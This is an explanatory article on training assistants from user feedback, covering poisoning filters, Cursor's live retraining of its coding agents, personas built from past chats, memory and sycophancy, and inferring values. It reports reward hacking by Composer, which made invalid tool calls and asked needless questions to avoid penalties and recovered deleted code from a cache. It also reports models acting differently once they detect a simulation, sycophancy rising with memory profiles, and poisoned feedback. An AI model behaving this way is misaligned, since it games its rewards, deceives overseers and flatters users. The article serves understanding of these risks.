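Judging users as well as individual labels cut the error from 31% to 12%, because a troll who mislabels one message tends to mislabel others. But only 54% of the examples this filter removed were mislabelled. It caught 83% of the bad labels, and since about 40% of all labels were bad, it must also have removed nearly half of the good ones. That loss was worth accepting when there were many trolls, but when all users were honest, most of the filters made the model slightly worse.

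None of the six filters that Ju and colleagues tried against the trolls in the last column improved on ordinary training, and most made the results worse. The researchers suggest this was partly because the data held no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the cross-check had nothing to learn from. Feedback poisoning on an obscure topic also leaves the data without correctly labelled examples, so such a filter would probably be least useful against the attack that is hardest to dilute.

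The researchers also tried two filters on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. Considering a user's other messages again helped to identify the bad ones. However, this tested how well the filters found bad messages, and the users had not voted on anything.

### When the unusual rater is honest

A filter based on disagreement can't distinguish liars from people who see things differently. Suppose it drops anyone whose labels differ from the model's predictions more than 30% of the time. A woman rates jokes, 40% of which are about a group she belongs to, and she marks those as offensive while most people don't. The filter drops all her labels, including the ones everyone agrees with. The next model learns from fewer people like her, so those who remain look even more unusual. But the filter keeps the labels of someone who votes with the majority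 nine times out of ten and misleads the system the tenth time.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three common methods for removing spam annotators, people who label without doing the work, on relatively subjective tasks. Most spammers' labels resembled those of good annotators, and the few spammers the methods could reliably identify tended to follow a fixed pattern. Spammers' labels were often less random than everyone else's, so filters that look for unusual labels can keep the spammers and remove honest people with minority opinions.

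An honest minority and a coordinated attack can produce the same votes, so collecting more votes won't separate them. A developer could ask the people concerned for their reasons or have other users review suspicious feedback, though both take human time. Ju and colleagues compare this kind of review to the way Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism. It would also help to apply strict filters only where there is a right answer, and not to disagreements about taste or offence.

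### Keeping votes away from facts, and checking before release

That distinction suggests another defence, which is to leave votes on factual claims out of training. A developer can check a reliable source to see whether the S&P 500 fell by 9%, regardless of how many people liked the answer. Users often notice real mistakes first, so it would be sensible to check the claim when a factual answer gets a thumbs-down, without training the model on the vote itself. Someone would still have to decide which replies count as factual, and many mix facts with advice. The rule also wouldn't cover insecure code, which makes no false claim about the world and was the one attack that worked well in free answers.

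General test scores won't reveal this kind of damage, so checks before release have to target the subjects the new votes concerned. The developer knows what those subjects are, and can ask the old and new models about them and examine the answers that changed. For code, automatic tools can search for known security faults. These checks take time, and someone must judge whether each change is an improvement. They could also miss a backdoor, since, as Souly and colleagues point out, the bad behaviour appears only when the trigger does. A falsehood aimed at ordinary users is easier to find, because it has to appear in answers to ordinary questions.

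## Cursor's coding agent, retrained on its users' work every few hours

Programmers give feedback on an AI system's code without having to vote on it. They keep the code, rewrite it or delete it, because they need their program to work. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, turns these reactions into rewards and can release a retrained model several times a day. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how it does this for Composer, an agent that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).)

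Whether programmers keep the agent's edits is a far more plentiful signal than emoji, since they have to keep, change or delete almost every one. The signal is still ambiguous, because people may keep code that is right, code that is too much trouble to fix, or code they haven't read closely. They may also delete good code because their plans have changed.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

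In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore stay silent whenever it is less than 25% sure, though nobody has programmed that rule into it. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion. Without that, a model could do well by suggesting little more than closing brackets.

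The version that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement was almost entirely a drop in rejected suggestions. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they now accepted about 25 of 79, and rejections fell from 75 to 54.

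Few others have enough users to try this. The team behind RLinf, an open-source training framework, rebuilt the method for *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), but used a language model instead of programmers to score the completions. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly higher than the score of a model from the same family about 20 times its size. This shows that the training works when the judge is consistent and always responds, but the experiment didn't test it with real users, who may ignore a good suggestion because they were interrupted.

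### A new version every five hours

Each cycle for Composer starts with billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from people's work with the current version. The editor records how users respond to the model's work, and Cursor converts these responses into rewards and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through automatic tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if it is not noticeably worse. A cycle takes about five hours, whereas Tab's took between one and a half and two hours.

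The hurry has a mathematical reason. Both models learn by policy gradient, a method that estimates which change to the weights $\theta$ would raise the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big(R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, and $R$ is the reward for that action. The last factor is the change in weights that would make the action more likely. Training averages these changes, each multiplied by its reward. The formula holds exactly only when the actions come from the current model $\pi_\theta$, but after an update, the existing data come from an earlier version.

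Suppose Monday's data show that programmers keep slightly more code when it comes with a comment or two. If a developer trains on that data again and again, the model will write more and more comments, because the data include no reactions to a file with forty of them. Data from Tuesday's version of the model would include users' complaints. Jackson and Trapani's team make the general point that training on old data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

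Even fresh data are noisy. If 10% of requests led to a dissatisfied reply and an update cut that share by 3%, to 9.7%, a developer would need about 140,000 requests to each version for a good chance of detecting the difference. Real use also gives the model only one attempt at each task, whereas in simulated training it can try the same task 16 or 128 times. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the training infrastructure, draws this contrast in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, recorded a few weeks after the launch of Composer 2. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, the two failures were probably due to the model. A single failure with one user might be due to a hard task or a vague request, so Cursor needs large batches to average out these effects.

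Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, calls live training "pretty inefficient" in the same podcast, because many of the processors sit idle while fresh data come in. Live training also can't create a good model from scratch, since people would stop using a bad one and give no feedback. Cursor first teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation. But models sometimes detect the simulation, and Cassano says they then try tricks that earn reward there and behave differently in production.

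### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with users who let the editor choose a model. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These gains are modest for one version, but a company that can update several times a day may hope to accumulate them. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error, so outsiders can't judge how certain the first two gains are. Some of the drop in complaints may come from the faster responses. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, so improvement on them partly just confirms that the training worked, as with OpenAI's thumbs ratings. Still, flattery is less likely to make users keep a program that crashes than to make them press thumbs-up.

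### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer found two faults in its reward, and both allowed it to escape blame for work it was likely to get wrong.

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, presumably as useless data. Discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, because the model isn't penalized for it. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed the reward by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. In the hypothetical case above, an invalid call would then earn −1, making a real attempt the better choice.

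In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a question, which changes no code, carried no risk of a penalty. This is harder to fix because a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, and Cursor wants Composer to ask in those cases. With the numbers above, asking would score higher than editing only when the edit was less than 50% likely to succeed. Cursor's reward also had a quirk, which the company has not explained, that kept the incentive from ever reversing, so Composer would have edited less and less without a fix. Staff noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. They have not published the new formula, but one simple option is to penalise each question. With a penalty of 0.6, asking would score higher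 only when the edit was less than 20% likely to succeed.

Tab also gets a reward of zero for doing nothing, which is useful because the programmer isn't held up when Tab makes no suggestion. But an agent that doesn't do the job it was asked to do has wasted the programmer's time.

The second fault could also have made Composer look better in an A/B test. Suppose users keep 90% of the edits on 80 routine requests and 40% of the edits on 20 risky ones. If the agent edits every time, users keep 80 of 100 edits. If it asks a question on half the risky requests instead, they keep 76 of 90. The share of edits kept rises from 80% to 84%, a larger gain than Cursor reported, but users get four fewer edits they wanted. Nothing suggests that this produced Cursor's result, but the share of edits kept means little without the number of edits made.

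### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward can contain a fault. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and are less forgiving than a simulation, where a cheating model just gets a higher score. "If our reward truly captures what users want", they write, then raising it leads by definition to a better model, and each attempt at reward hacking serves as a bug report.

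The conditional is true, but it assumes that the reward captures what users want, and on at least two occasions Cursor's did not. Users who received a broken tool call may have been as unforgiving as Cursor says, but the company was discarding those examples, so the model never learned from their displeasure. A hack can serve as a bug report only if someone recognises it, as staff did with the clarifying questions when they noticed a change in the rate of edits.

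Cursor catches cheating in simulations in much the same way. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. In one case, monitoring tools caught the model recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, they caught it decompiling a finished program to reconstruct the missing part.

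The company could make a stronger version of its argument. When a programmer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted original to find, so that kind of cheating can't work in real use. A programmer also finds out at once when code won't run, whereas a chatbot's user may never learn that advice was bad. Real users therefore expose cheating that leaves visible damage, and they do so on a wider range of tasks than any simulation could cover.

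The automatic tests before each release also offer some protection, if they are sound. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that a later model had an unfair advantage on CursorBench because a copy of the company's own code had accidentally got into its training data. A five-hour cycle also leaves little time for staff to try the model themselves, which gave OpenAI its only warning about the flattering ChatGPT update.

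### What a programmer notices within an hour

Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Some faults show up in that time, and others can't.

| Fault | When it usually becomes visible |
|---|---|
| The code does not run, or fails an existing test | Within minutes |
| The agent ignored an instruction or changed the wrong file | When the programmer reads the result |
| The code fails on rare inputs | When such an input arrives, perhaps weeks later |
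| The code has a security flaw | At an audit or an attack, or never |
| The code duplicates existing code or is badly organised | When someone next has to change it |

Faults in the last three rows can earn a full reward. Suppose programmers keep 95% of edits that use a short, insecure method and 93% of edits that use a longer, safe one, because the longer one takes more reading. Training will favour the insecure method even though every user gave honest feedback. In the MIT study in the previous section, it took an attacker to promote code that skips a security check, but here busy programmers would promote insecure code unintentionally.

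Even people who check code carefully can miss many faults. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment tested programs before judging them and still approved many faulty ones. Cursor's users have more time than those students and can run the code in their own projects, but most are trying to finish a task, and nobody pays them to find faults.

Waiting longer before judging an edit would reveal more of its faults. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% rise in "accepted and retained characters" for its coding assistant, a measure that also looks beyond the moment of acceptance. Cursor could go further and check after two months whether an edit had survived review and whether it had caused any failures. But at one version every five hours, it could have released nearly 300 versions by then, and the feedback would concern a model it had long since replaced. Survival is also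 an imperfect measure, since badly organised code may last for years because people are afraid to change it.

One way around this is to run a security scanner on each edit and include its findings in the reward, which could catch some faults before they cause problems. The model could then learn to write flaws that the scanner misses, so someone would have to compare the scanner's findings with what later went wrong. Cursor already sells tools that could supply both kinds of evidence. Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* introduced one that looks for security problems in a codebase and another that follows a change into production and flags anything it breaks.

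Longer tasks will delay feedback anyway. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result. But that feedback may reveal less about individual steps. Cursor notes in its account of Composer 2.5 that one bad tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. So the company also trained that model on short hints inserted where the mistake occurred, much as OpenClaw-RL does with users' corrections. A programmer who returns to find changes in 40 files is also less likely to read every line.

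It is unclear how much live training contributed to Cursor's newest models. Grok 4.5 was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' exchanges with agents, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes reinforcement learning weighted toward problems that take many hours. Neither that announcement nor the one for Grok 4.5 mentions the five-hour cycle.

In March, Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, each trained on how that organisation's programmers work. The quality of such a model would depend on which edits those programmers accept. Programmers at a firm with strict code review discard insecure edits early enough for the model to learn from it, but a model trained at a firm without strict review would learn to treat those edits as acceptable.

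## Inferring one person's preferences from past conversations

Cursor was exploring a version of Composer for each organisation. An assistant can also adapt to one person by using what that person has already written to it, without asking them to rate replies or state their values. In 2025, Jin and colleagues at Meta trained a model on people's past conversations. In 2026, other researchers at Meta tested agents that keep notes on each user and leave the model unchanged.

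### Complaints in a million conversations

In the million WildChat conversations that Jin and colleagues used, users retry a request with feedback far more often than they give praise (26.5% of their messages against 1.25%). The rest of their messages open a conversation (27.1% of all messages), make a new request (40.4%) or retry a request with nothing added (4.8%). After the fifth turn of a conversation, retries with feedback make up 83% of messages.

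How much feedback a study finds depends on how it defines feedback. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection, *WildReward* (2026) counts 17% as negative feedback and about 82% as neutral. When opening messages are excluded, 36% of the messages in Jin and colleagues' data are retries with feedback, about twice *WildReward*'s share of negative feedback. A message like "now add some statistics" could be a complaint about the first answer or a new request.

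### Rewriting answers and scoring them against a persona

The first method uses messages in which a user asks for a better answer and says what to change. Suppose someone asks how to build a habit of drawing, gets a vague answer and asks for concrete numbers. The model rewrites its original answer using that request, and the two answers become a training pair in which the rewrite is preferred.

The second method doesn't rely on users' complaints, because most requests don't lead to one. A language model reads a user's past conversations and writes a persona, a short summary of what the user seems to prefer. The model being trained then writes 64 answers to one of the user's requests. A reward model scores each answer using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair.

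Both methods train on these pairs with DPO, the method from the first section, but add the persona $p$ to the prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y_w,y_l)}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,p)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x,p)}\right).$$

Removing $p$ gives back the ordinary loss, but including it matters when users disagree. Suppose half of them want detailed answers and half want brief ones, and each group chooses the length it prefers in 73% of its own pairs. Over all pairs, detailed and brief answers win equally often, so ordinary DPO learns nothing about length. With the persona in the prompt and $\beta = 0.5$, a model that started out giving detailed answers half the time would give them 88% of the time to the first group and 12% to the second. All users still share one set of weights. The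 model has learned how to use a persona, which is supplied as text rather than stored in the weights.

Such disagreements are common in the personas. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to prefer expansive answers and 36% concise ones. 60 percent seemed to want expert-level answers, and 24% seemed to want answers a beginner could follow.

### How much the conversations contributed

Jin and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters. They held back the last five conversations from each of 100 users and had a judge model compare the trained model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's answers to a standard set of requests with a reference model's answers. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers. The table includes two control models, one trained on rewrites made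 without seeing the complaint and one trained on scores that ignored the persona.

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply (persona in prompt) | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 47.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 54.9% | 35.2% |
| Scores without the persona | 48.4% | 77.0% |
| Scores with the persona | 52.5% | 77.9% |

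The most impressive figure is 77.9%, but personas added almost nothing to it, since the version that ignored them reached 77.0%. This is unsurprising because AlpacaEval's requests don't come from users with a history. The comparison with ChatGPT is a better test of learning from conversation. In that comparison, using the complaint added 7.6 points and using the persona added 4.1, though about two-thirds of the gain from rewriting was achieved without the complaint.

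In a study of ten people, participants preferred the trained models' replies to the original Llama's in 73 to 74% of cases. The requests came from other people's conversations, so participants had to guess what a stranger would have liked.

The researchers also applied the rewriting method to reasoning, where average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. They trained only on mathematics, but scores on science and general knowledge rose too. No public collection of conversations in which users complain about reasoning errors existed, so they simulated the complaints. They took 10,000 faulty solutions in which people had already marked the wrong steps, and had a simulated user point out the error without correcting it. Few real users could probably find such errors. The researchers also reported no results for a model trained on rewrites made without the complaints, so the complaints'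 own contribution is unknown.

The study used fixed data and one small model. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a live loop, in which the model learns from reactions to its own latest replies, but they did not build one. They also replaced ChatGPT's replies in the training data with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on another company's outputs. Some users' complaints may therefore concern faults that the Llama replies don't have.

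### Complaints are a noisy signal

Before training, Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original and filtered the rest for quality. Without this filtering, the gain over the untrained model in the comparison with ChatGPT shrank from about 23 points to 2.5. The complaints were therefore useful mainly after a reward model had filtered them. Reward models generally learn from other people's ratings, so the annotators this approach was meant to replace still had a large influence on the result.

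Liu and colleagues also found complaints unreliable as training data, especially for longer requests. They trained two small models to imitate a stronger model's rewrites of criticised replies. In all four comparisons on longer requests, models trained on rewrites made with the complaint in view scored lower than models trained on rewrites made without it (31.8 instead of 51.7 in the worst case). Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the request is already clear. Jin and colleagues got better results from complaints, perhaps because they filtered them and also trained the model to avoid the original replies.

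Even clear feedback can teach a model to comply when it shouldn't. Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot for going along with an attempt to get harmful content, and *WildReward* notes complaints about correct refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of the replies Liu and colleagues sampled, so an average would hardly show the effect.

### Agents that keep editable notes

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores what it learns about each user in a separate set of short notes. When a user asks for "my favourite drink", the agent looks for a relevant note. If it finds none, it asks the user before acting and saves the answer. If the user objects afterwards, the agent rewrites the closest existing note or adds a new one. In the paper's example, Kate first says she likes Coke, then that she prefers tea when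 sleepy, and later that she has switched to coffee.

The researchers tested this with language models playing 40 users in household tasks, such as fetching and putting away objects, and 20 in online shopping. After the agent had learned each user's preferences, they tested it without feedback. They then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again and tested it again. The table shows the share of test tasks it got right.

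| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asks first only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns from corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions before acting did worse than an agent with no memory after preferences changed. Once it had a note, it saw no ambiguity and stopped asking, so it kept serving Coke to someone who no longer wanted it. In shopping, it improved after the change, perhaps because products have many features and its notes still had gaps to ask about. The agent without memory also did better on the second household test, which suggests that the new preferences were easier to guess, so the scores from before and after the change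 aren't strictly comparable.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on mistakes. If a user's preferences change $K$ times over $T$ tasks, a fraction $\gamma$ of the tasks are ambiguous, and the agent asks up to $k$ well-chosen questions with $m$ possible answers each, the expected number of mistakes grows no faster than

$$K + \gamma\,T\,m^{-k}.$$

If a user's preferences change five times over 1,000 tasks and 10% of the tasks are ambiguous, then, ignoring constant factors, the agent would make about 30 mistakes by asking one four-way question per ambiguous task, and about 11 by asking two. Asking more questions doesn't reduce the roughly five mistakes that come from preference changes, because the agent discovers a change only by getting something wrong.

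The proof assumes that users correct the first mistake after every change in their preferences. The simulated users were similarly reliable, but real people often leave mistakes uncorrected. If someone corrects only one mistake in five, the agent will make five mistakes on average before it learns of each change.

### When a profile goes out of date

People also change what they want without saying so. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains six-month chat histories for 360 simulated users, in which a life event changes what the user wants. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she wants direct answers. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The benchmark then offers models five replies, one of which suits the old preference.

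All 25 models tested chose the outdated reply more often than random errors would produce. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points in two of the newest models. This suggests that the models could retrieve what a user had said but did not infer that it no longer held.

It is less clear that the models should have inferred the new preferences. The researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which makes low scores more likely, and some histories contain no sign of the new preference except the event itself. Becoming a chief executive, for example, doesn't mean that someone has stopped enjoying Socratic discussion. To see how often life events change people's preferences, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about preferences related to events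 they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events shifted several of those preferences by a large amount. An assistant that revised its profile after every new job or house move would therefore be wrong more often than one that left it alone. Asking the user would usually be better, but the assistant must first notice that its notes might be out of date.

Tests built on other kinds of change give similar results. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which draws on records of real users' activity, the system that best tracked changed preferences still relied on outdated ones 25.7% of the time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four models on users' preferences for how an assistant behaves, and judged all of them insufficient.

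An outdated profile can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose someone asks for brief answers during a busy month, and the assistant keeps its answers brief for a year. If the person rarely bothers to object, the log fills with short answers that they seem to have welcomed, and the next summary of the log will describe someone who likes brevity.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Dreaming* (June 2026) that ChatGPT's saved memories tend to become outdated. A background process now revises them, so that a note about the user going to Singapore in July becomes a note about having gone. This works for facts with a date attached, but the process has much less information to use when a user gradually loses a taste for something without mentioning it.

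### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

Even an accurate profile can make a model more sycophantic, because a person's beliefs indicate what they would like to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas in which a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted the replies that gave no hint that the writer was at fault. Adding a memory profile of a student raised the rate of such replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 30%. The rate rose by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

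Giving those first three models the students' full conversations instead of the profile raised the rate by only 2 to 12 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the researchers think this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profile. If so, developers could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and counted only inappropriate agreement. Placing a user's profile directly before the question increased such agreement in every model, by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the effect depends on the profile matching the user. However, the researchers wrote each question to tempt the particular user in the profile, which probably makes the match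 matter more than it would in ordinary use.

Length alone does not seem to be the cause. In their test, a long stretch of unrelated science and coding questions slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, and when it came between the profile and the question, the total increase fell to 2.4 points. But Jain and colleagues found that two models became more agreeable after long conversations with no personal content. For one of them, Llama 4 Scout, the researchers had to discard 55% of those conversations because the model produced gibberish in response.

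Neither study measured harm, and the small increases in newer models suggest that training can limit the effect. But profiles contain the kind of information that let Williams and colleagues' chatbots identify users whose positive feedback they could win through manipulation.

### What users can see, correct and delete

Chatbots save most memories about their users without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. In 96% of cases, the user's message contained no request to remember anything. About half of the memories held psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, and 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly found that 95% of 7,051 memory updates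 were automatic.

According to OpenAI, users can correct the summary of what ChatGPT remembers and can sometimes see which memories or past chats contributed to a reply. They can also use a temporary chat, which neither uses nor creates memories. The option "Don't mention this again" does not delete the original information. Deleting a chat may leave behind a memory made from it, and deleting that memory does not delete the chat. To remove a detail completely, a user has to delete it everywhere it is stored, including in files and connected apps.

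In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how well such controls work in five commercial assistants, using accounts for two invented people. When asked about specific personal details, the assistants revealed on average 21 percentage points more of them than the visible memory listed. In that test, Claude had no gap and Copilot had a gap of 35 points. After the researchers deleted everything, direct questions still recovered 27% of the details from ChatGPT and 24% from Copilot, but almost none from Claude or Gemini. OpenAI warns that deletions may not take effect immediately, which may explain some of this.

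None of these controls changes a model that has already been trained on the conversations. If a company has trained its shared model on Kate's complaints, as Jin and colleagues did with complaints from WildChat users, deleting her notes does not alter the model's weights.

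## Asking people to say what they value

A developer who builds a persona from someone's chat logs is guessing what that person wants. More logs may not improve the guess, because different values can explain the same behaviour. The developer can sometimes distinguish between these explanations by asking the person what they value.

In an invented example, an assistant comments on Ana's short stories, and its developer wants to know whether she values candour but enjoys praise in the moment, or values comfort. Under either hypothesis, she would approve 70% of flattering replies. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Each thumbs-up therefore multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.7, and each flattering reply without one by 0.3/0.3. Both ratios are 1, so odds that start even are still even after ten thousand votes.

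Then Ana writes, "correct me when I am wrong". Suppose 80% of people who value candour would say this, and 40% of people who value comfort. The odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{candour})}{P(\text{comfort})} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.4} = 2,$$

so the probability that she values candour rises to two in three. A second, independent statement of the same strength would raise it to 80%, though repeating the same sentence would add little.

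*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the general point that when two theories predict identical data, no data can change their relative probability. This doesn't matter for prediction, because either theory will do. But Ana's assistant has to decide whether to tell her that her ending doesn't work, and the right choice depends on which hypothesis is true.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

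A developer could look for other behaviour that separates the hypotheses, such as whether Ana rewrites the passages that a candid reply criticised. But she might do that because she values the criticism or because it made her anxious. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores actions by how much the person values them, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$, and any pair with

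$$p(R) = \pi$$

fits it perfectly. For any values whatsoever, some planner completes the pair. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the values and always produces $\pi$. So without assumptions about how people make mistakes, even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation is compatible with any values.

Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that some absurd explanations are very short. In one, the person values nothing and merely follows a fixed routine. In another, the person values doing exactly what they do. An explanation can also be reversed. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

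$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so a person who pursues their values competently looks the same as one who has the opposite values and gets everything backwards. The reversed explanation is only slightly longer.

Their poker example shows how this could happen in a single decision. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. That hand is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may be trying to win the money because she trusts the odds, or trying to flatter Bob by losing because she trusts his confidence. These opposite aims lead to the same action. Watching Alice play when she knew Bob's cards would help, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who judge one another this way are already making many assumptions.

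Part of their argument is less secure than the theorem, because they only conjecture that any sensible account of a person is more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible account could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate behaviour as complicated as a human's. Physicists face a similar choice between laws of nature and a bare list of events, and they still rely on simplicity. However, simplicity offers little protection against the reversed explanation, which would be the worst one to act on.

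Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. Observation alone cannot supply these. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers an optimistic scenario in which a few such assumptions would be enough, and a developer could supply them by labelling some examples.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn both people's rewards and their biases from modest assumptions. They simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, moving around a small grid toward rewards. In one version, the researchers assumed that people plan in the same way on similar tasks and told the network the true rewards on some of them. In the other,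 they assumed that people act close to optimally. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the losses from the network's imprecise planning were far larger than this gain. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases. That knowledge can be useful even if it is imperfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but a less wrong one caused smaller errors.

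The theorem also applies to asking people what they value, because speaking is behaviour too. Ana's sentence is evidence that she values candour only if people who value candour are more likely to say it. The figures of 80% and 40% are a normative assumption of this kind. The assumption is fairly safe, since people usually know something about what they want, but it can be wrong.

### Turning a dialogue into a reward model

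*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that interviews a person about a value and uses the interview as a reward model for that person alone. An earlier version, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), explains the steps in more detail, using a simulated orchard. Four agents each own a quarter of a six-by-six grid scattered with apples and garbage. The blue agent earns rewards for picking apples anywhere on the grid, and the user wants it to do so respectfully.

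The user starts by naming the value. The system sorts more than 1,000 recorded episodes of the agent's behaviour into clusters of similar episodes and shows the user the most typical episode from each cluster, so a handful of examples covers very different kinds of behaviour. After each one, the system asks whether the agent acted respectfully and why, and the user answers in one to three sentences.

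A language model then reads the answers alongside a text version of each episode and guesses which features the user is judging by. It might suggest that the user cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and that it could also matter whether the agent picks up garbage or takes other agents' apples. The user accepts or rejects each suggestion and explains why. If the user's view of respect has changed, they can judge the first examples again.

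Next, the system looks for episodes it can't yet judge. Given the whole conversation, the language model assigns each remaining episode a probability $p_1$ of being respectful and $p_0$ of being disrespectful. Its uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|.$$

An episode at 90% to 10% has an uncertainty of 0.2, and one at 55% to 45% has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about the second. It adds the user's explanation to the conversation and, in the full design, keeps asking until no episode is very uncertain. The finished reward model is the same language model with the conversation in its prompt. It approves an episode if $p_1$ is larger than $p_0$. Nobody has to retrain any weights, and the user can read everything the verdicts depend on.

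### Respectful farmers and self-driving cars

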